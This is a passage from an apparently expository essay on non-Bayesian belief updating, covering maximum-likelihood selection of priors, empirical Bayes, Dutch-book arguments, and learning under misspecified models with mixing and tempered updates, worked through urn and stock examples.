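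They also show that the data may be unable to supply the weight. They study degrees of possibility, which run from 0 to 1 and always reach 1 somewhere, in place of probabilities. Raising the weight on the evidence can then only lower the overall score of prior and evidence together, so a person who chose the weight with the best score would always choose the smallest one allowed. (Whether a tempered update can beat Bayes' rule when the model is wrong is a separate question.)

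### Averaging over urns or selecting one

In the cab problem, maximum likelihood picks a state. In RML it picks a prior, and this makes a large difference to the result. Take the modified urn, with 30 red balls, at least 20 blue and at least 10 green. Three people learn that the ball drawn is not green:

| Person | Blue balls expected at first | Probability of blue after "not green" |
|---|---|---|
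| Bayesian who considers every possible blue share equally likely | 35 | 7/13 (53.8%) |
| Bayesian who holds the benchmark prior | 40 | 4/7 (57.1%) |
| RML agent with the same benchmark | 40 | 5/8 (62.5%) |

Averaging turns the first person's several priors into one. To find the probability that the ball is blue, this person multiplies the blue share in each possible urn by the weight on that urn and adds up the results. They find the probability of "not green" in the same way. Bayes' rule uses only these two numbers, and someone with a single prior of 30 red, 35 blue and 25 green balls would have the same two. This holds for any weights and any announcement, so a Bayesian who averages over priors always updates the average prior by Bayes' rule.

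No set of weights on the possible urns can reproduce both of the RML agent's answers. A Bayesian would have to be certain that the urn holds 50 blue balls to reach 5/8 for blue after "not green", and certain that it holds 40 green balls to reach 4/7 for green after "not blue". Both can't be true, because with the 30 red balls the urn would then hold 120 balls rather than 90.

Strzalecki's objective connects the two procedures if a person applies it to the weights on the urns and then uses Bayes' rule within each urn. Starting from equal weights, the results are:

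| Weight on fit L | Probability of blue after "not green" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52.9% |
| 1 (averaging) | 53.8% |
| 10 | 59.1% |
| 100 | 62.3% |
| No limit (selection) | 62.5% |

The announcement is such weak evidence about the urn that a person who gives fit ten times its proper weight still moves only about 60% of the way from averaging to selection.

A strong dislike of uncertainty also leads to selection. Suleymanov notes that RML implicitly gives the plausible priors equal weights. With equal weights, the urn that made the news most likely is also the most probable afterwards, so a person with a μ of 1 or more would choose it even with an L of 1. If the weights differ, this person chooses the prior with the largest product of weight and likelihood, as Ortoleva's hypothesis-testing agent does after a surprise. Even the most probable urn can have a low probability. There are 31 possible urns,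 and "not green" raises a Bayesian's weight on the one with 50 blue balls only from 3.2% to 4.0%, yet the RML agent then calculates as if it were the only one.

### Using the same data twice

Statisticians have long argued about a similar procedure called *empirical Bayes*. An analyst starts with a family of priors that has an adjustable setting, such as how widely the prior spreads its probability. The analyst calculates the probability each prior gave to the data, called its *marginal likelihood*, and uses Bayes' rule to update the prior with the highest one. I. J. Good named this *type II maximum likelihood*. *Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) treats it as the same updating rule as Gilboa and Schmeidler's, which supplies the first two steps of RML.

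A respectable argument supports choosing the prior that maximizes the marginal likelihood. Rizzelli, Rousseau and Petrone (2024), in *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning*, point out that the marginal likelihood also measures how well a prior forecasts the data, because it is the product of the probabilities that the prior assigned to each observation just before it arrived. Maximizing it therefore selects the prior that would have forecast the data best.

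The standard complaint is that the analyst uses the same data twice, once to choose the prior and again to update it. The statistician Dennis Lindley is supposed to have said that only an empirical Bayesian is worse than a frequentist. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) defend the point behind the joke in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*. The posterior looks Bayesian, but the analyst treats the chosen prior as if they had known it all along. This makes the analyst too confident, and their intervals contain the truth less often than claimed.

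In the urn example, the RML agent uses "not green" twice. The agent first revises the number of blue balls from 40 to 50, which raises the probability of blue from 4/9 to 5/9. The agent then rules out the green balls, which raises it to 5/8. A Bayesian with the benchmark only rules out the green balls, and goes from 4/9 to 4/7.

Lindley's remedy, worked out with John Deely in 1981, was to put weights on the versions of the prior and average over them. Polson and colleagues argue that computers have made this averaging so easy that analysts no longer have a good excuse for the shortcut. But the analyst still has to choose the weights, and Rizzelli and colleagues note that these usually have adjustable settings of their own, which the analyst may again be tempted to choose from the data. Easier computation also doesn't help a person facing Ellsberg's urn, who has no weights to begin with.

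Good defended selection as an approximation to averaging that works when one version of the prior fits far better than the rest. Polson and colleagues give the example of William DuMouchel's method for finding drug side effects in large databases of reports. With thousands of combinations of drug and side effect, the data determine the prior's settings so precisely that full averaging gives nearly identical answers. In the urn example, however, "not green" was only 1.6 times as likely with 50 blue balls as with 20, so Good's defense gives RML very little support after a single announcement.

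Held and colleagues proposed a compromise that keeps every prior and weights its posterior by the probability the prior assigned to the data. In the modified urn, this gives 7/13 for blue, the same answer as a Bayesian who considers every blue share equally likely. The two methods differ when several priors assigned the data the same probability, because Held and colleagues then take the lowest and highest posteriors among those priors, which gives a range. Like maximum likelihood, the compromise has the weakness that someone must first remove the unreasonable priors.

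### When more data brings the answers together

Selection and averaging usually give nearly the same answer after many draws. Suppose someone draws 90 balls from the modified urn, replacing each one, and gets 30 red, 35 blue and 25 green. They then learn that the next ball is not green. A person who selects the urn that best fits the whole record picks the one with 35 blue balls and gives blue a probability of 53.8%. A Bayesian who started with equal weights on the possible urns gives it 53.7%. With no earlier draws, the gap was almost 9 percentage points.

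*Bayes and empirical Bayes* (Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo, 2012) gives conditions under which the Bayesian and empirical Bayes posteriors merge as the sample grows. The selected prior then converges to the version that most favors the truth. Rizzelli and colleagues found that, in ordinary cases, the empirical Bayes posterior is a particularly good approximation to the posterior from that ideal prior, better than the normal distribution usually used for large samples.

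The exception is a family of priors that can collapse onto a single value. For example, a researcher might measure an effect whose true size is zero. The researcher uses a bell-curve prior centered on zero and chooses its width by marginal likelihood. Whenever the estimate falls within one standard error of zero, the best-fitting width is zero, and the researcher becomes certain that there is no effect. This happens about 68% of the time, however large the sample. A Bayesian with a fixed width always assigns some probability to a small effect, so the two posteriors never merge.

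*Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models* (Marinacci and Massari, 2019) shows that when people keep all their priors and update each one, the posteriors eventually agree if every prior gives every candidate model some weight and the data clearly favor one candidate. The favored candidate need not be true. Suppose someone thinks an urn is either one third or two thirds white. One of their priors gives the two possibilities equal weights, and the other gives the whiter urn a weight of three quarters. If 60% of the balls are white, both posteriors settle on two thirds, which is wrong but closer than one third.

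If the draws alternate between white and red, the posteriors never agree. The two candidates are tied after every second draw, so the forecasts of white keep returning to their starting values of 50% and 58%. Selecting a prior based on the whole record doesn't help, because a person would adopt the second prior after each white ball and have no basis for choosing after each red one. Marinacci and Massari suspect that investors are in a similar position, because decades of stock returns have not produced one clearly superior model.

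The updating rules can also agree when the data cannot settle the question. Giacomini and colleagues discuss estimates of how strongly the supply of labor responds to wages. Data on wages and employment, however plentiful, narrow the answer to a range but give no information about where in the range it lies. Priors that differ only within the range give the data the same marginal likelihood, so full Bayesian updating and maximum likelihood updating both keep all of them and agree from the first observation.

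### A sure loss

While there is still little evidence, selection exposes a person to a losing series of trades. In the modified urn, an RML agent who is about to learn whether the ball is green has an expected posterior for blue of 7/9 × 5/8 = 35/72. The benchmark gives blue 32/72. The expected-posterior property therefore fails by 3/72, or 1/24, and a bookmaker can collect that fraction of a stake.

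A bet pays $168 if the ball is blue and nothing if it is red. If the ball is green, the bet is off and the seller refunds the price. The agent values this bet at 4/7 of $168, or $96, before the draw and at 5/8 of $168, or $105, after learning "not green". The bookmaker buys the bet from the agent before the draw and, if the ball is not green, sells it back. The agent then loses $9, which is 3/56 of the $168, and breaks even if the ball is green.

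To make the loss certain, the bookmaker adds a side bet before the draw that gives the agent $2 if the ball is not green and costs them $7 if it is. Under the benchmark, the chance of green is 2/9, so the agent considers the bet fair.

| Trade | Ball is not green | Ball is green |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sells the bet on blue | +$96 | $0 |
| Agent buys it back | −$105 | $0 |
| Side bet | +$2 | −$7 |
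| Total | −$7 | −$7 |

Philosophers call such a scheme a *diachronic Dutch book*. A Bayesian with the benchmark prior would be safe from it, because they would value the bet on blue at $96 both times.

One reply is that the bookmaker must know the agent's plausible priors. The agent pays $105 only because they think there could be 50 blue balls, and a bookmaker who doesn't know this can't set the side bet correctly. This protects people whose revisions are unpredictable well, but it protects an RML agent less, because after "not green" this agent always values the bet on blue above the Bayesian price. A bookmaker who knows only this can leave out the side bet, never lose money, and profit whenever the ball is not green.

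The agent can also refuse the first trade. Suleymanov cites Marciano Siniscalchi's work on people who foresee that they will depart from their plans. Such an agent knows they would later pay $105 for a bet they are about to sell for $96, so they refuse the sale even though it looks fair by their present beliefs. Quoting $105 to both buyers and sellers before the draw wouldn't solve the problem, because that price would conflict with their current odds on blue and red, and the bookmaker could exploit the conflict immediately.

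The argument also assumes that the agent buys and sells at a single price, which a maxmin agent with the same plausible priors would not do. Before the draw, they would sell the bet on blue only for $105 or more, in case there are 50 blue balls, and buy it only for $67.20 or less, in case there are 20. They would therefore refuse the bookmaker's offer of $96. This fully answers the argument for people who dislike ambiguity, but Suleymanov's agent is ambiguity-neutral and so trades as if they had one prior. Foresight is the better defense for this agent, but RML does not specify whether they have it.

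### Learning in stages

An RML agent also has to remember more than a Bayesian does. In the four-state example from Suleymanov's paper, the agent learns that state 3 is impossible and gives states 1, 2 and 4 probabilities of 9/20, 6/20 and 5/20. If the agent then learns that state 2 is also impossible, applying Bayes' rule to these probabilities gives state 1 a probability of 9/14. But if the agent had learned both facts at once, RML would have given state 1 a probability of 2/3.

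The discrepancy arises because the first posterior is only a best guess. It divides the probability of "state 1 or 2" between the two states in the benchmark's three-to-two ratio and omits the surviving priors that gave state 1 a larger share. The person needs those priors when the second piece of news arrives.

| What the person carries forward | State 1, if state 3 is ruled out first | State 1, if state 2 is ruled out first |
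|---|---|---|
| Only the latest RML posterior | 9/14 (64.3%) | 15/23 (65.2%) |
| The surviving plausible priors | 2/3 (66.7%) | 2/3 (66.7%) |
| The benchmark alone, with Bayes' rule throughout | 3/5 (60%) | 3/5 (60%) |

The order of the news changes the answer for a person who forgets the surviving priors, but not for one who remembers both them and the benchmark. Chain-coherence, one of Suleymanov's conditions on the plausible priors, makes this possible by ensuring that the first announcement never eliminates all the priors needed for the second. The set of two tipsters at the horse race lacked this property, and there the order mattered even to someone who remembered which tipster had survived.

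Forgetting causes no error if the states left after the later news all belong to one minimal unambiguous event. If the person rules out state 3 and then learns that state 4 is impossible, the first posterior already has the benchmark's odds of 9 to 6 between states 1 and 2, so Bayes' rule gives the right answer.

A person who uses Bayes' rule or a tempered update with a fixed L needs to remember only the latest posterior, whereas an RML agent has to carry a whole set of priors from one piece of news to the next. That is a heavy demand on people who supposedly found the original information too hard to use. Shu and Wu find that the grouping of signals changes people's beliefs. An RML agent with a rich set of priors and a perfect memory would not show this effect, so the finding fits RML only if people forget some of the priors they had not ruled out.

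## Can a non-Bayesian rule do better when every model is wrong?

A Bayesian with enough data will normally find the process that generates the data if it is among the candidate models. This is not assured when every candidate is wrong, and some non-Bayesian rules then forecast better than Bayes' rule.

### Where Bayesian beliefs end up

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when all of a Bayesian's candidates are wrong, the Bayesian's beliefs concentrate, under certain conditions, on the candidates with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version for much larger models and gave conditions that determine how fast the beliefs concentrate.

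*Under-reaction* (Massari, 2025) gives an example that can be applied to a simple stock. Suppose the stock rises on half of all days, but an investor considers only two models, in which it rises on 40% or 70% of days. The divergence from the truth is 0.020 for the 40% model and 0.087 for the 70% model. Each rise multiplies the odds of the 70% model by 7/4, and each fall multiplies them by 1/2. One rise and one fall therefore multiply them by 7/8, so even odds would become 794 to 1 against the 70% model after 50 rises and 50 falls.

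The investor therefore ends up forecasting a 40% chance of a rise every day. Someone who instead kept a probability of two thirds on the 40% model and one third on the 70% model would forecast exactly 50%. A mixture of models can therefore do better than the best single model, which is the one Bayes' rule selects.

Esponda and colleagues extended Berk's result to people whose actions affect the data they see. The closest candidate then depends on how often the person has taken each action, and those actions need not converge.

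### Moving only part of the way

Bervoets and colleagues studied an agent who mixes the old belief with the Bayesian posterior, giving the posterior a weight λ that shrinks as observations accumulate. The weights must meet two conditions:

- They add up to infinity, so that the agent never effectively stops learning.
- Their squares have a finite sum, so that the effect of chance dies out.

Weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions. A constant weight fails the second condition, and weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on fail the first. Bervoets and colleagues also give a looser version of the second condition, which allows weights that shrink as slowly as one over the square root of the number of observations.

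The other assumptions are fairly standard. There are finitely many candidates and outcomes, every candidate gives every outcome positive probability, and the observations are independent draws from one unchanging process. The agent initially gives every candidate positive probability. Bervoets and colleagues proved that the agent's forecasts then converge, with probability one, to those of the mixture of candidates closest to the truth. If the truth is a mixture of the candidates, the forecasts converge to the truth. In the long run they are never worse than a Bayesian's, because a single candidate also counts as a mixture.

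The expected-posterior property helps to explain why. By the agent's own forecasts, the average Bayesian posterior equals the current belief. But if the stock rises more often than the agent expects, the average posterior shifts toward the model that predicted more rises:

| Current probability of the 70% model | Forecast of a rise | Average Bayesian posterior of the 70% model, with rises on half of days |
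|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 10.8% |
| 33.3% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 60% | 58% | 57.6% |

An agent who takes small steps follows these averages, because the effects of individual rises and falls largely cancel. The agent's belief therefore drifts toward one third, where the forecast is right.

A Bayesian's steps are too large for the 70% model to recover once it has become very improbable. A rise multiplies its probability by about 1.75 and a fall by 0.5, so a rise and a fall together reduce it. If the agent moves only a fifth of the way to the Bayesian posterior each time (λ = 0.2), the multipliers are 1.15 and 0.9. Their product is 1.035, so the model recovers. In this example it recovers for any λ below two thirds.

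With a constant λ, the belief keeps fluctuating instead of converging. Bervoets and colleagues proved that if λ is small enough, the belief is close to the best mixture nearly all the time.

Even a form of confirmation bias can improve forecasts. Suppose a stock rises on two thirds of days and the two models predict 75% and 25%. A Bayesian ends up forecasting 75%. An agent who always weights rises more than falls, by 4 to 3, ends up at 73%, which is closer to the true two thirds. But if the agent gives more weight to whatever supports the currently favored model, the outcome can depend on the agent's initial beliefs. With a ratio of 3 to 1, the agent may settle on 75%, like the Bayesian, or on 40%.

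### Candidates that tie

Bervoets and colleagues illustrate their theorem with three equally common outcomes and three wrong candidates. Each candidate gives one outcome a probability of one fifth and the other two outcomes two fifths each:

| Belief | Forecast of the three outcomes | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of the first candidate | 20%, 40%, 40% | 0.049 |
| Split evenly between the first two | 30%, 30%, 40% | 0.009 |
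| Split evenly among all three | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 |

The mixing agent's belief converges to the even split among all three candidates, so its forecasts become correct. The agent could in principle rest at any belief in the table, since the average posterior equals the current belief at each one, but the first two beliefs are unstable. If the agent splits nearly all the probability between the first two candidates, the third candidate's average posterior is about 1.06 times its current probability, so its probability grows. Proving that agents always leave unstable resting points was the hardest part of the proof, because resting points can form continuous lines.

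The Bayesian never settles on one candidate in this example, because all three are equally far from the truth. Each time an outcome occurs, the candidate that gave it a low probability loses half its odds against each of the other two. Suppose the three outcomes have occurred 95, 100 and 105 times in 300 draws. These counts are ordinary, but the Bayesian is now 97% sure of the first candidate and forecasts the first outcome with a probability of 21%. The favored candidate will keep changing forever as more draws arrive. Berk had noted that beliefs need not converge when several candidates tie.

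In a second example, diet affects sleep and both affect health, but the agent wrongly assumes that diet and sleep are independent. For instance, one candidate might be that 90% of people eat well and 90% sleep well, and another that 10% do each, with the two habits independent in both cases. In an even mixture of these candidates, half of all people eat well, and 82% of those who eat well also sleep well. The mixture therefore has a correlation that neither candidate has.

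An agent who mixes candidate models can learn the true correlation if the candidates are varied enough, while a Bayesian who settles on one cannot. Bervoets and colleagues describe this as converging to the correct causal model, which seems too strong because the agent has learned to predict which habits go together but not why. Every candidate still implies that changing someone's diet would have no effect on their sleep.

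### Forecasting well without finding the true state

Better forecasts of the data don't always come with more accurate beliefs about the state that generates the data. Suppose the market stays good and two thirds of jobs reports are favorable, but investors think that reports match the market 90% of the time. A Bayesian investor correctly becomes certain that the market is good. A mixing investor settles on a probability of 17/24, or 71%, because that belief implies that two thirds of reports will be favorable.

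If the investor instead has the reports backwards and thinks they match the market only 10% of the time, the Bayesian becomes certain that the market is bad. The mixing investor still gives a good market a probability of 7/24, or 29%. Bervoets and colleagues give both examples in more abstract form and conclude that mixing brings beliefs closer to the true state only when the Bayesian fails to find it. Mixing protects people from becoming confident in the wrong state, but it can also keep them unsure when a Bayesian would learn the truth.

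They suggest that the lingering doubt could serve as a warning. If the candidates all make different forecasts and one of them is true, the mixing agent eventually becomes nearly certain of it. An agent who is still undecided after a lot of data therefore has reason to suspect that the model is wrong.

### Traders who underreact

Massari studies a market where a Bayesian trades with someone who always moves a fixed fraction of the way to the Bayesian posterior. Economists have often argued that people with irrational beliefs eventually lose their wealth in markets. In Massari's model, both traders are equally patient, start with the same finite list of candidate models and see the same data.

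Massari proved that the underreacting trader can never lose everything to the Bayesian, whatever the data. But the Bayesian does lose everything to the underreacting trader if some mixture of candidate models fits better than the best single one and the underreaction is strong enough. In the stock example, this requires λ below two thirds. Someone who always forecast 50% would gain an average of about 2% a day on the Bayesian. The underreacting trader gains less because their forecasts fluctuate around 50%.

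The guarantee of survival can be weak. In a simple version of the model with two equally likely candidates and equally rich traders, a λ of 0.2 guarantees the underreacting trader at least 1/32 of the Bayesian's consumption, and a λ of 0.05 guarantees only about a millionth. These are worst cases, but they suggest that a trader could survive and still be very poor for a long time.

### Would a richer model do as well?

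The Bayesian in these examples assumes that a single candidate generated all the data. A Bayesian investor could instead think that each day's movement comes from one of the two models at random, with an unknown share of days following the 70% model. This investor considers every mixture of the two models, so by Berk's theorem their forecasts also converge to 50%.

The two approaches give similar answers. If the investor considers every share equally likely, one rise increases the expected share from 50% to 54.5%. Mixing with a λ of one third gives the same 54.5%, whereas a Bayesian who thinks one model generated everything moves to 63.6%. After more observations, the match is only approximate. Statisticians have long used the mixing rule as a fast substitute for the full calculation, and Fortini and Petrone (2019), in *Quasi-Bayes properties of a procedure for sequential learning in mixture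 models*, showed that in the long run someone using it behaves like a Bayesian with a mixture model. Early on, the order of the observations affects the rule's result, but it would not affect that Bayesian's.

Statisticians call this rule *predictive recursion*, and they also had a convergence theorem for it. *Convergence rate for predictive recursion estimation of finite mixtures* (Martin, 2011) proved that the rule converges to the mixture closest to the truth when the list of candidates is finite and no two mixtures give the same forecasts. If the best mixture includes every candidate, suitable weights make the error shrink almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of observations. Bervoets and colleagues also cover cases where different mixtures give the same forecasts.

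Massari offers three replies to the suggestion that people should use a richer model. The strongest is that people learn more slowly with a richer model when one of the original candidates is right. In that case, an underreacting trader who considers only the original candidates takes all the wealth of a Bayesian who considers every mixture of them. Another reply is that some models, such as a regression and a machine-learning algorithm, can't be combined. But the underreacting trader already averages the forecasts of all the models, and a Bayesian could treat each way of averaging them as a candidate.

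The last reply is that a Bayesian would never want a richer model, because they are certain that the truth is on their list of models. This is correct, but the same certainty would also stop them from adopting a non-Bayesian rule as protection. Someone who chooses to underreact as protection must already suspect that the list is incomplete.

### The separate case for tempering

Underreaction alone does not produce the better forecasts. A tempered update, which gives the evidence a weight below 1, also underreacts. With a weight of one half, one rise and one fall together multiply the odds of the 70% model by 0.94 instead of 0.875, so its probability still shrinks toward zero, only more slowly. Bervoets and colleagues show that tempered and Bayesian beliefs end up on the same candidate if one candidate is closest to the truth. Tempering reduces every candidate's gains and losses by the same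 proportion on the logarithmic scale, whereas mixing limits the share of its probability that a candidate can lose after one observation.

The statistical argument for tempering concerns problems where the list of candidate models is very long relative to the data. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulated a simple case in which half of the data points lay exactly at zero and the rest were random noise around a flat line. The Bayesian could fit polynomial curves of up to degree 50 but assumed the noise was equally large everywhere. The flat line was the best candidate, but with 100 data points the Bayesian fitted a wiggly curve that predicted badly. An evidence weight of about 0.4 fixed the problem, and so did removing the points at zero.

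In related simulations with no limit on the number of variables, the Bayesian moved toward ever more complicated models as the data grew. This doesn't contradict the result of Bervoets and colleagues, who assume a finite list. With one large but finite model, the Bayesian eventually recovered, but needed far more data than if the model had been correct.

The trouble here comes from averaging many wiggly curves, which lets the Bayesian imitate noise that varies from place to place, although no single candidate allows such noise. The average assigns the data a higher probability than the best candidate does, but its central predictions are worse. Grünwald and van Ommen say that ordinary Bayes is fine for someone who cares only about the probabilities assigned to the data, but they recommend tempering to people who want predictions with small squared errors.

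The two arguments for underreaction therefore have different aims. Bervoets and colleagues want the agent to use a mixture because it assigns better probabilities than any single candidate. Grünwald and van Ommen want to keep the Bayesian from relying on such a mixture when it makes point predictions less accurate.

The right evidence weight depends on the truth, which the analyst doesn't know. Grünwald and van Ommen choose it by checking how well different weights would have predicted each observation from the earlier ones. Choosing it by empirical Bayes did not reduce the weight nearly enough. Their predictive method did almost as well as Bayes' rule when the model was correct, though they say it isn't yet known how often the problem occurs in real data.

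Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, provide a different foundation. Someone who wants to estimate a median may have no idea what process generates the data, and so no likelihood. They can instead score each possible median by its distance from the data:

posterior ∝ prior × exp(−w × loss)

Here *w* is a positive weight. Bissiri and colleagues derive this form largely from the requirement that the result be the same whether the data arrive together or in pieces. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, they set *w* to 1 and obtain Bayes' rule, even when the model is wrong. Their argument therefore justifies a general family of updates but does not by itself favor tempering.

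With other losses, someone has to choose *w*, because the size of a loss depends on its units. Measuring it in cents instead of dollars, for example, multiplies it by 100. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) argues that the weight is part of the decision problem, since probability theory doesn't determine it. On this view, the result may be a good basis for a decision without describing what anyone believes.

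### Do people underreact for this reason?

Bervoets and colleagues cite Benjamin's finding that people underreact more as samples grow, which fits a shrinking λ. But participants in the bag experiments knew what each bag contained, so their model was correct and underreacting only made their answers worse. They might have been following a habit that is useful outside the lab, where their models are usually wrong. To test this, an experimenter could vary how much reason people have to distrust the list of candidates and see whether λ changes.

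The habit would also explain only some of the evidence, because it can't account for overinference from weak signals. Overinference requires a λ above 1, and Bervoets and colleagues found that beliefs may then swing wildly without settling.

### Does RML forecast better?

The theorem by Bervoets and colleagues doesn't cover RML, and Suleymanov's representation theorem concerns which beliefs RML permits, not how accurate they become. How well an RML agent forecasts in a problem like this depends on which priors the agent considers plausible.

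In the example of 300 draws with counts of 95, 100 and 105, suppose every plausible prior assumes that one of the three candidates generated all the data. The prior that makes the data most likely is then certain of the first candidate. The agent forecasts the first outcome with a probability of 20%, slightly worse than the Bayesian's 21%, and will keep switching candidates as more data arrive. If the plausible priors instead allow each draw to come from any mixture of the candidates, the agent picks the mixture that matches the observed frequencies and forecasts 31.7%. With more data, this forecast approaches the correct one third. A Bayesian who considered the same mixtures would also approach one third, so the improvement comes from allowing mixtures, not from how the agent selects among them.
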